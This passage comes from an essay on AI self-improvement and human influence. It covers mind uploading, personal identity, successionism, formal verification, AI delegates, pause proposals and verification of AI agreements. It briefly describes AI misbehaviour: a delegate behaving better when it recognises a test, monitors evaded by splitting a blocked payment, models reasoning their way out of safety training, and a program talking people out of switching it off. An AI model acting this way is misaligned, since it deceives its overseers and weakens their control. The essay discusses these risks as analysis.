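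Human uploading is much further off. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. It describes a possible human project only "in about a decade or more", with more than $10 billion from governments, industry and donors. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, many neuroscientists think that mapping all the circuits of a human brain and working out what they do is beyond current technology. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to collect brain data for five years and train a model on it, as well as doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. If the model only learns to reproduce the recordings, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

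*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines some people's hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking while superintelligent AI is being developed. The timing looks unfavourable, since OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI might speed up brain research enough for emulations to arrive in time, but people would then be relying on AI to develop them.

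### One percent a month

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers replacing a brain gradually. Tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and then replace them. In his example, the devices replace 1 percent of the brain of a man, Dave, each month for 100 months, which is about 860 million neurons a month, or more than 300 a second. Each new part responds to every signal exactly as the old one did, so Dave behaves just as he would have anyway, even after none of his biological brain is left.

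Chalmers first considers whether Dave would still be conscious. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have ended it. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that Dave would most likely stay fully conscious. Dave's case differs from that of people with brain damage who deny that they have gone blind, because his brain still works as well as it did before.

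Chalmers then argues that the man at the end would still be Dave. If Dave is the same person after each month as he was before it, he must be the same person after 100 months. Anyone who disagrees has to say in which month he died. Chalmers can also shrink the steps until a critic has to claim that replacing one neuron is fatal, even though people lose neurons all the time.

A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees. If each month preserved 99 percent of whatever matters and the losses compounded, only about 37 percent would be left after 100 months. Chalmers replies that the body replaces much of the brain's matter over the years, and hardly anyone thinks this is slowly killing us. This is a good reply to the idea that new material is enough to destroy a person, but it is weaker against the view that a person must be biologically alive, because the body's own repairs keep the cells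 alive and the devices don't.

Chalmers also predicts that gradual uploading would convince most people, because their uploaded friends would say that everything seemed the same. He may well be right, but these reports would be poor evidence of survival. The new parts produce the same behaviour as the old ones, so the friends would say this whether or not it was true.

If uploading Dave over 100 months is safe, it is hard to see why doing it in 100 hours or 100 seconds would not be. In the fastest version, a scan destroys the whole brain at once, and the program is then started elsewhere. Chalmers is inclined to think that Dave would survive even this, but he would hesitate to try it himself. If the scan left Dave's brain intact, most people would say that the man with Dave's body was Dave and the other was a copy. It is unclear why destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave.

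### Staying the same person

On the psychological view, a person survives through a chain of memories, intentions and character traits, each helping to cause the next. On the biological view, survival requires the same living brain or body. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so the digital Dave would be Dave only if the biological one were gone.

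Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological connection, not identity. He imagined surgeons dividing a brain and putting the halves into two bodies, where both work. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. But if one half alone would have been enough for survival, a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. The original is psychologically connected to both people, and Parfit concluded that this is enough. Direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an old intention, can weaken with time. A woman of eighty may have few direct connections with herself at eight, although overlapping connections run through the years between.

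| View | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Upload that later changes completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Dave survives | Dave probably survives | Dave survives if each change preserves enough continuity |
| Biological | Dave dies at some point | Dave dies | Dave is already dead |
| Closest continuer | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives unless something closer to him exists |
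| Parfit | Dave loses little that matters | Dave loses little that matters | Dave may lose most of what matters |

The psychological rows assume that an upload can be conscious. In a 2009 survey cited by Chalmers, 34 percent of 931 professional philosophers favoured a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. Respondents also considered a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent death. The 2020 edition covered uploading itself, which about 27 percent leaned towards calling survival and 54 percent death.

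In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who merge with AI by replacing more and more of the brain might end their own lives without realising it and leave a different being in their place. She and Joseph Corabi had earlier argued that people couldn't survive uploading, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. They objected that a destructive scan could move someone from Australia to the United States without the person passing through the places in between, which objects don't do. Chalmers replied that some objects do, since a decree could move a university to another town in an instant. But a patient's survival, unlike a university's location, can't be settled by decree.

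Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a continuous stream of consciousness, doctors could upload one person to two places, and the two results could not both be that person. Chalmers answers that in gradual uploading the new parts stay connected to the remaining brain throughout, so it would be hard to build two separate replacements. If someone did build two, the case would resemble Parfit's divided brain, which is just as puzzling without computers.

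Schneider's caution is still reasonable, because people who upload to keep their jobs would undergo a procedure that more than half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey were inclined to call death.

### Changed beyond recognition

Even if Dave survives, he reasons no better than before, because each new part does only what the old part did. He may run faster, but so can his rivals. To keep up as they improve, he would have to change how he thinks, and the argument about replacing 1 percent a month does not cover that kind of change.

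Schmidhuber considers uploading physically plausible, but his warning in the Scientific American essay that competing uploads "will eventually have to change beyond recognition" leaves Dave with a dilemma:

- If he keeps a human way of thinking and human wants, rivals without those limits outperform him and he loses ground.
- If he replaces whatever holds him back, he may keep up, but he is no longer human and may no longer be Dave.

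In both cases, merging fails to give a recognisably human person lasting influence, which is what link 6 promised.

The second half of the dilemma confuses being human with being the same person. A baby grows into an adult with a very different mind without dying. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of the mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. On Parfit's view, however, the chain of continuity could remain unbroken while every direct psychological connection disappeared, and the final being might then have little of what mattered to Dave about his own survival.

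Competition also makes gradual change harder. At 1 percent a month, Dave would need more than eight years to overhaul his mind, and a company that released a new AI model every three months would release 33 in that time. If he changed faster, he would have less time to notice that an upgrade had altered something he cared about. A Gödel machine could evaluate each rewrite using its existing utility function, but Dave has no complete written statement of his values.

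Dave might still pass on some of his aims. His upload could change everything about how it reasons and still protect his grandchildren. That would preserve some of his influence, much as a will or a charitable trust does, but people can set up a trust without uploading themselves.

### Bostrom's empty society and Hanson's ems

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could remove much of what makes life worth living. In one scenario, uploads replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the same work more cheaply. An upload might buy a better module for arithmetic, then others for planning and negotiating. Each purchase makes the upload more competitive, but eventually no part of it may be conscious. The result could be a technologically advanced society containing nobody whose welfare matters.

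In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humour, music, games and friendship partly because these helped their ancestors to reproduce, for example by showing off their abilities to possible partners and allies. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, say through an inspection of their code, those activities would become a waste of time. Competitors that gave them up could pay for more copies of themselves.

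The loss of consciousness is the more speculative of these outcomes. Competition produced conscious animals, so consciousness may be useful or may come with useful kinds of thinking. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle this, because it concerns parts that preserve the brain's organisation, while Bostrom's modules would change it. Predicting the loss of leisure takes fewer assumptions, since an hour of rest uses computing time that a rival could use for work.

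Robin Hanson, an economist who also advises Eon, imagines a more familiar world in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are emulations of human brains. Employers mostly copy a small number of exceptionally productive people, and because copies are cheap, wages fall almost to the cost of running an em. Ems work most of the time, but they still have friends, status and love affairs, and they spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a biological human. Hanson expects this era to last only one or two calendar years, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand.

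Ems stay recognisably human because Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Competition can determine whom employers copy and how hard the copies work, but it can't yet split their minds into parts, as it does in Bostrom's paper. The two accounts could therefore describe successive stages of the same process.

Competition would also affect what ems believe about survival. Employers could copy an em for a few hours' work and then end the copy. Hanson expects many ems to regard this as more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying. Ems who saw it as death might refuse, so employers would copy them less often. Eventually nearly all ems might accept the practice, but their acceptance would not be evidence that they were right.

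Hanson's scenario depends on emulations arriving before other kinds of AI can do most human work. That looks unlikely now that AI systems write most of the code at leading laboratories and nobody has a validated emulation of a fly. Emulations that arrived later would compete with machines that engineers could already redesign freely, so the long stable period Hanson describes might never begin.

### Savings, taxes and a world authority

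The dilemma applies only to uploads that have to compete to keep running. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to run a mind, and competition has pushed wages down until a mind that works all the time earns exactly that. Dave spends 30 percent of his time on friends and rest, so he earns $7,000 and falls $3,000 short each year. Without savings, he has to change or stop running, but $300,000 in savings earning 1 percent a year would cover the gap and let him stay as he is indefinitely.

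Property would therefore protect some uploads from this pressure, but only while courts enforced their rights and prices stayed affordable. If richer AI systems bid up the price of computing until running a mind cost $50,000 a year, and wages rose to match, Dave would fall $15,000 short and need a 5 percent return.

Governments could also change what competition rewards. In the original example, a 30 percent tax on the earnings of minds that never rest would leave them with $7,000 too, so they would no longer gain by giving up friendship. The tax could pay for the uploads that fell short. But officials would need to know how minds spent their time, and untaxed minds in another country could still grow faster.

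For this reason, Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the outcomes he feared. He used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. A singleton could limit copying or protect less efficient ways of life. But if it made a bad choice, there would be no rival that might make a better one.

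Partial limits could still help for a long time. People still own the computers AI systems need to multiply. If most AIs later left for space, as Schmidhuber expects, uploads wouldn't need to match them if they were content with a small share of the Earth's energy and something stopped the AIs from taking that share too. "Eventually" in Schmidhuber's prediction could mean decades or many thousands of years, depending on such limits.

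### Successors or extinction

Schmidhuber doesn't regard the dilemma as a tragedy. "Don't think of humans as the crown of creation," he wrote in the 2017 essay, which presents civilisation as one step in the universe's path towards greater complexity. In his 2024 talk, he compared the present to the time when chemistry became biology.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, went further in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, arguing that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.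 Sutton allowed that the successors might include augmented humans, and suggested that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

Competition is unrestricted in Bostrom's paper too because there is no world authority, but Bostrom treats that absence as a problem to solve. Even if Sutton is right that nobody can prevent succession, that doesn't make succession good. Most people want to postpone their deaths even though they can't prevent them.

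Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, calls views like these pro-extinctionist. Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who objects only to final extinction can accept a future with no humans in it. Torres thinks this obscures what is at stake for the people who would die or never be born. Comparing AI to children also overlooks a difference, because parents normally hope to live alongside their children, and children don't usually replace everyone else's family as well.

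In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested why such views appeal to people. People who build AI and believe it might destroy humanity face a painful conflict. The idea that replacement is noble or inevitable relieves that conflict, and ideas that bring relief tend to spread. This may explain why some people welcome successors, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a comforting belief can also be true.

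People disagree partly about what the successors would be like. Bostrom's society without conscious minds might be more complex than ours, so it could count as progress if complexity were all that mattered, but few people would be proud of such successors. The case for welcoming them would be stronger if they were conscious, happy and kind. However, nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and unrestricted competition would select for whatever spreads.

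If everyone uploaded and the last biological human died, the species would have ended. Billions of people might still be alive on the psychological view of personal identity, but everyone would be dead on the biological view. Parfit's followers would ask how much of each person's memories, plans and affections remained.

Some people might willingly give up their humanity to take part in what Schmidhuber describes, and others would refuse. A slow transition that protected people's property and energy could leave room for both, but people couldn't freely refuse in a race where those who stayed unchanged couldn't afford to stay alive.

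## Keeping human influence without merging

Link 6 is false if people can keep their influence without merging. They might have machines prove that software meets human requirements, use AI systems that explain things and act for them, slow AI development, or pass laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Each would break the argument at a different place.

### Proving what software will do

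Formal verification means writing a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and proving that the program meets it for every possible input. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space that holds 20 characters. A longer name could overwrite other data, and attackers have long used mistakes like this to take over computers. A tester can try thousands of names, but a proof can cover every name by showing that the program copies a name only after confirming that it fits.

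Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and it went roughly like this:

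1. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests these libraries by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The team took 239 of these tests.
2. They turned each test into a specification: for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error.
3. Claude wrote the proofs, and patched bugs that it found along the way.
4. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed that each proof established its specification.

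The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

Nobody needs to read those 180 million lines. People choose the specification, a small program checks the proof, and people can refuse to run any software without a proof. For the properties it covers, verification lets people keep influence over programs they can't understand, which stops link 4 from leading to link 5.

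However, the guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of one kind of processor running one task at a time under Linux. It doesn't cover faults in real hardware or programs that do several things at once, and a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

### Why many aims make poor specifications

A proof can show that code matches its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. Fedorin (2026) raises this problem in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, asking, "but is it the spec we wanted?"

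*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false algebraic claim: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The translator turned the claim into formal language but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, and in logic "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is impossible. A proof checker would therefore accept the false claim. Similarly, a bank could prove that every loan its software marks as "large" has a human signature, even if the software never marks any loan as large.

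Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the studies they cite support their claim. When leading AI models described real systems in a formal language, nearly all the descriptions were grammatical but scored only about 46 percent on how well they matched the actual code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reaches a similar conclusion about translating plain-language requirements for AI agents and warns of false assurance.

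People can test a specification against the thing it describes if that thing already exists. Claude also wrote a program that runs part of the Python language, with a proof that the program follows a formal specification of Python. The team then compared the program with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. A specification of fairness can't be tested this way because there is no standard version to compare it with.

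*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. Engineers can say exactly what the engine should do, but no formula defines a good seat. Similarly, an insurer can easily specify that its system never pays out more than $10,000 without a signature. But to specify that the system treats customers fairly, the insurer would have to choose something measurable, such as equal refusal rates in every district, and the system could equalize the rates by refusing valid claims in some districts.

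Some of the aims that matter most for human influence can be only partly proven. Engineers might prove that a program stops within a second of someone pressing the off switch, but not that it will never talk people out of pressing it, because that depends on how people respond, and nobody has a formal model of people.

### Advisers and delegates

When people can't specify an aim precisely, they might rely on an AI system that understands roughly what they mean. An AI adviser explains a decision and leaves the person to make it, while an AI delegate acts on the person's behalf within limits they have set. For example, a tenant's adviser could read a 40-page lease and point out that she would have to pay for a new boiler. Her delegate could negotiate with the landlord's AI and accept any rent below $1,500.

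Advisers weaken link 4 by helping people understand what is going on, as GPT-6 Astra helped Moshkovitz with the Unique Games proof. Delegates weaken link 6 because they can act at machine speed without their owners having to change. That speed is much of what merging was supposed to provide.

An owner can dismiss a bad AI delegate much as a client can dismiss a bad lawyer. Punishment may have no effect on software, but the owner can test a copy of it on a thousand invented cases, which a client cannot do with a lawyer. However, a capable system might recognise the test and behave better than it would in a real negotiation.

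The owner can also use runtime monitoring, in which separate software checks each action before the delegate takes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies this as the only approach in its survey that organisations have demonstrably put into everyday use. But such monitors look only one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably get the task completed safely. For example, a delegate that isn't allowed to pay $2,000 could pay $1,000 twice.

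Delegates would also preserve differences in wealth. If the landlord can afford a better delegate, the tenant may do worse than if the two had negotiated in person. She would still have more influence than someone with no delegate, so competition could make delegates nearly compulsory, much as it could with implants.

### The last piece of alignment work

None of this helps unless the AI reliably serves the person it represents. Alignment research aims to ensure that it does, and many people in and around the leading companies hope that AI will eventually do this research itself. Conitzer considers full automation almost a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research "is actually the last bit of alignment work we do". If that first system has the wrong aims when people start it and step back, nobody outside the process will correct it.

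He considers one possible exception, in which the AI consults simulated people as it works. A perfect simulation would be a way of asking real people, but nobody can build one. An imperfect simulation would rely on what the AI had learned about people, and learning this correctly is part of the problem people had handed to the AI.

There is some evidence that AI can do useful work of this kind. Claude agents far outscored human researchers in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. But people had set the task, so this was AI helping with alignment research, which Conitzer supports. He objects to removing people altogether. He notes that in the last two years, leading models have failed in several ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated, such as reasoning their way out of their safety training. A process designed beforehand might not check for the next such failure.

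Small risks also add up when each system builds the next. Suppose every model has a 1 percent chance of passing a serious, unnoticed flaw to its successor. The chance of this happening at least once in 50 generations is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. Later models might find and repair the flaw, and Anthropic allows that they might be wise enough to stop. Keeping people involved would help them notice such flaws, but Conitzer doubts that they could keep up if the process sped up sharply, so they would have to slow it down.

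### Calls for a pause

A pause could break link 1 by forbidding AI systems from building their successors, or link 2 by limiting how fast they do it. It would also give people time to understand existing systems. But it would do little about links 3 to 5 where they depend on systems companies already use.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front.

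Some observers questioned Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company had filed confidential papers for its stock-market listing only a week earlier. In February it had dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer said at the time that stopping while competitors went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". That position is consistent with the June conditions, but it means Anthropic can support a pause without giving anything up until its rivals agree to one.

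OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) went further and called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

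Any limit needs a clear definition of what it forbids. Conitzer asked an ordinary AI service to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, then tried out improvements when he asked for them. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that made it. A ban on AI building AI would cover his experiment unless the ban set a threshold for size or ability, and developers could then work just below that threshold.

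### Clune's reasons for going ahead

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, has co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, takes the dangers seriously and writes that he has lost sleep over them. He gives three reasons for continuing:

- **The benefits outweigh the risks.** Superintelligent AI could cure diseases, reduce poverty and stop people from destroying the natural world.
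- **Somebody will build it anyway.** Clune would rather that people who care about safety did it.
- **Self-improvement can make AI safer.** The open-ended search methods he works on can also look for dangerous behaviour. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts that might make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses it exposes.

The first reason depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Clune gives no figure for that. It is also a judgement about risks that fall on everyone, made by somebody whose company would benefit. The second is the familiar argument that others will do it anyway, and acting on that argument may make this more likely. The third is the easiest to check, since these methods exist and find real faults. However, these are faults that show up in a model's behaviour, and developers then have to decide what counts as a fault.

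### When each player wants to start

Conitzer's two-player game shows how much these reasons depend on the size of the risk. A player who starts gains 1 and causes expected damage *r* to both players. The table gives one player's total in each situation.

| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage adds up** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |
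| *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| **Damage doesn't add up** | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When *r* is 3/4 and the damage adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. Starting yields 1/4 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the other starts. Both therefore start and get −1/2, though they would have got 0 if both had held back.

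With *r* at 1/4 the game isn't a dilemma, because both players gain 1/2 when both start. This is close to Clune's first reason, and a player who believed it would see no point in a pause. With *r* at 3/2 and damage that adds up, players who recognise the risk will hold back without an agreement.

The last row is the case Conitzer compares to tenants lighting candles in a flammable house. Game theorists call it a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Starting brings −1/2 whatever the other player does. Holding back brings 0 if the other player also holds back and −3/2 if not. If *q* is the chance that the other player starts, holding back is better when

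−(3/2) × *q* > −1/2

which means when *q* is below one third. Each player has to be more than two-thirds sure of the other.

Real players may also disagree about *r*. If one company believes it is 1/4 and another believes it is 3/2, the first will start and the second will suffer damage it thinks far outweighs any benefit. The most optimistic player then decides for everybody, so changing that player's mind with evidence could help more than a treaty among the worried players.

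### What inspectors would have to detect

In the Stag Hunt, inspectors mostly have to reassure each side, since neither gains by starting alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they have to catch a player who does gain. Suppose both players have agreed to hold back, with *r* at 3/4, and each will start if it catches the other cheating. A secret start brings 1/4 if nobody notices and −1/2 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of detection, the cheater can expect

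(1 − *p*) × 1/4 − *p* × 1/2 = 1/4 − (3/4) × *p*

Cheating is no longer worthwhile when *p* is above one third. If *r* is only 0.6, cheating yields 0.4 if undetected and −0.2 if detected, so *p* has to be above two thirds to deter it. Inspectors therefore have to be better at detection when the players think the process is less dangerous. They must also detect cheating early, because a cheater that already had a decisive lead would have little to fear from a response.

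Anthropic compares verifying an agreement on AI development to verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked that missiles were gone. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses also do ordinary work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start by counting the chips at each data centre, ignoring sites too small for a large training run. But developers are learning to spread training across many small sites, so ignoring those sites is becoming less safe. Hospitals and businesses may depend on the large sites, so turning them all off would be very expensive. Inspectors would therefore need to show that chips in use were doing permitted work.

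Counting chips would also miss progress in algorithms, which can come from a small team with modest computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable. Search warrants for research ideas would be a serious intrusion even if they worked. Whistleblowers also need protection from their own governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses this problem along with more technical ones, such as finding hidden weaknesses built into chips.

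An agreement also gets harder to enforce as computers improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. Suppose that when the pause begins, a hidden site would need 24 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. If the site's computing power doubles every seven months, as the world's total has been doing, a project started there 14 months later would need only six. Inspections every nine months, though frequent enough at first, would then come too late. In Gan's model, matched safety research that both sides can verify keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it worthwhile until month 31.8. Limiting new chips would extend this period further, though chipmakers and their customers would resist it.

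### Decisions reserved for people by law

The most direct way to break link 5 is to forbid people to hand certain decisions to machines. The European Union has tried this in its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, another law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. Someone who consents can still contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

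The weak point is the word "solely". An insurance clerk who signs 200 drafts a day without checking them takes part in every decision, so her employer could claim that none is fully automated. Courts have sometimes rejected this kind of argument. When Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, it pointed to its human reviewers, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that their part was not much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it, even when the lender formally decides.

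These rulings came roughly five years after the rule took effect, and people can bring such cases only if they find out that a machine was involved. Governments can also change the law. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in 2025 to allow more automated decisions. Governments may face more pressure to loosen such rules as machines improve, especially if other countries let companies automate freely. Kulveit and colleagues' fear of gradual disempowerment also suggests that the officials who enforce the law may come to rely on AI themselves, making enforcement harder.

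When a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, reserving the decision for people means accepting more mistakes. It would be foolish, for example, to require a human to fire an airbag. The case for a human is better when a more accurate prediction wouldn't settle what to do. This happens when the decision depends mainly on what people want, such as whether to build a road through a forest, or when somebody must be accountable for it, such as whether to prosecute.

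A law could also define human review by what the reviewer does. It might require that the reviewer have enough time to read each case, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse. Regulators could test this by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.
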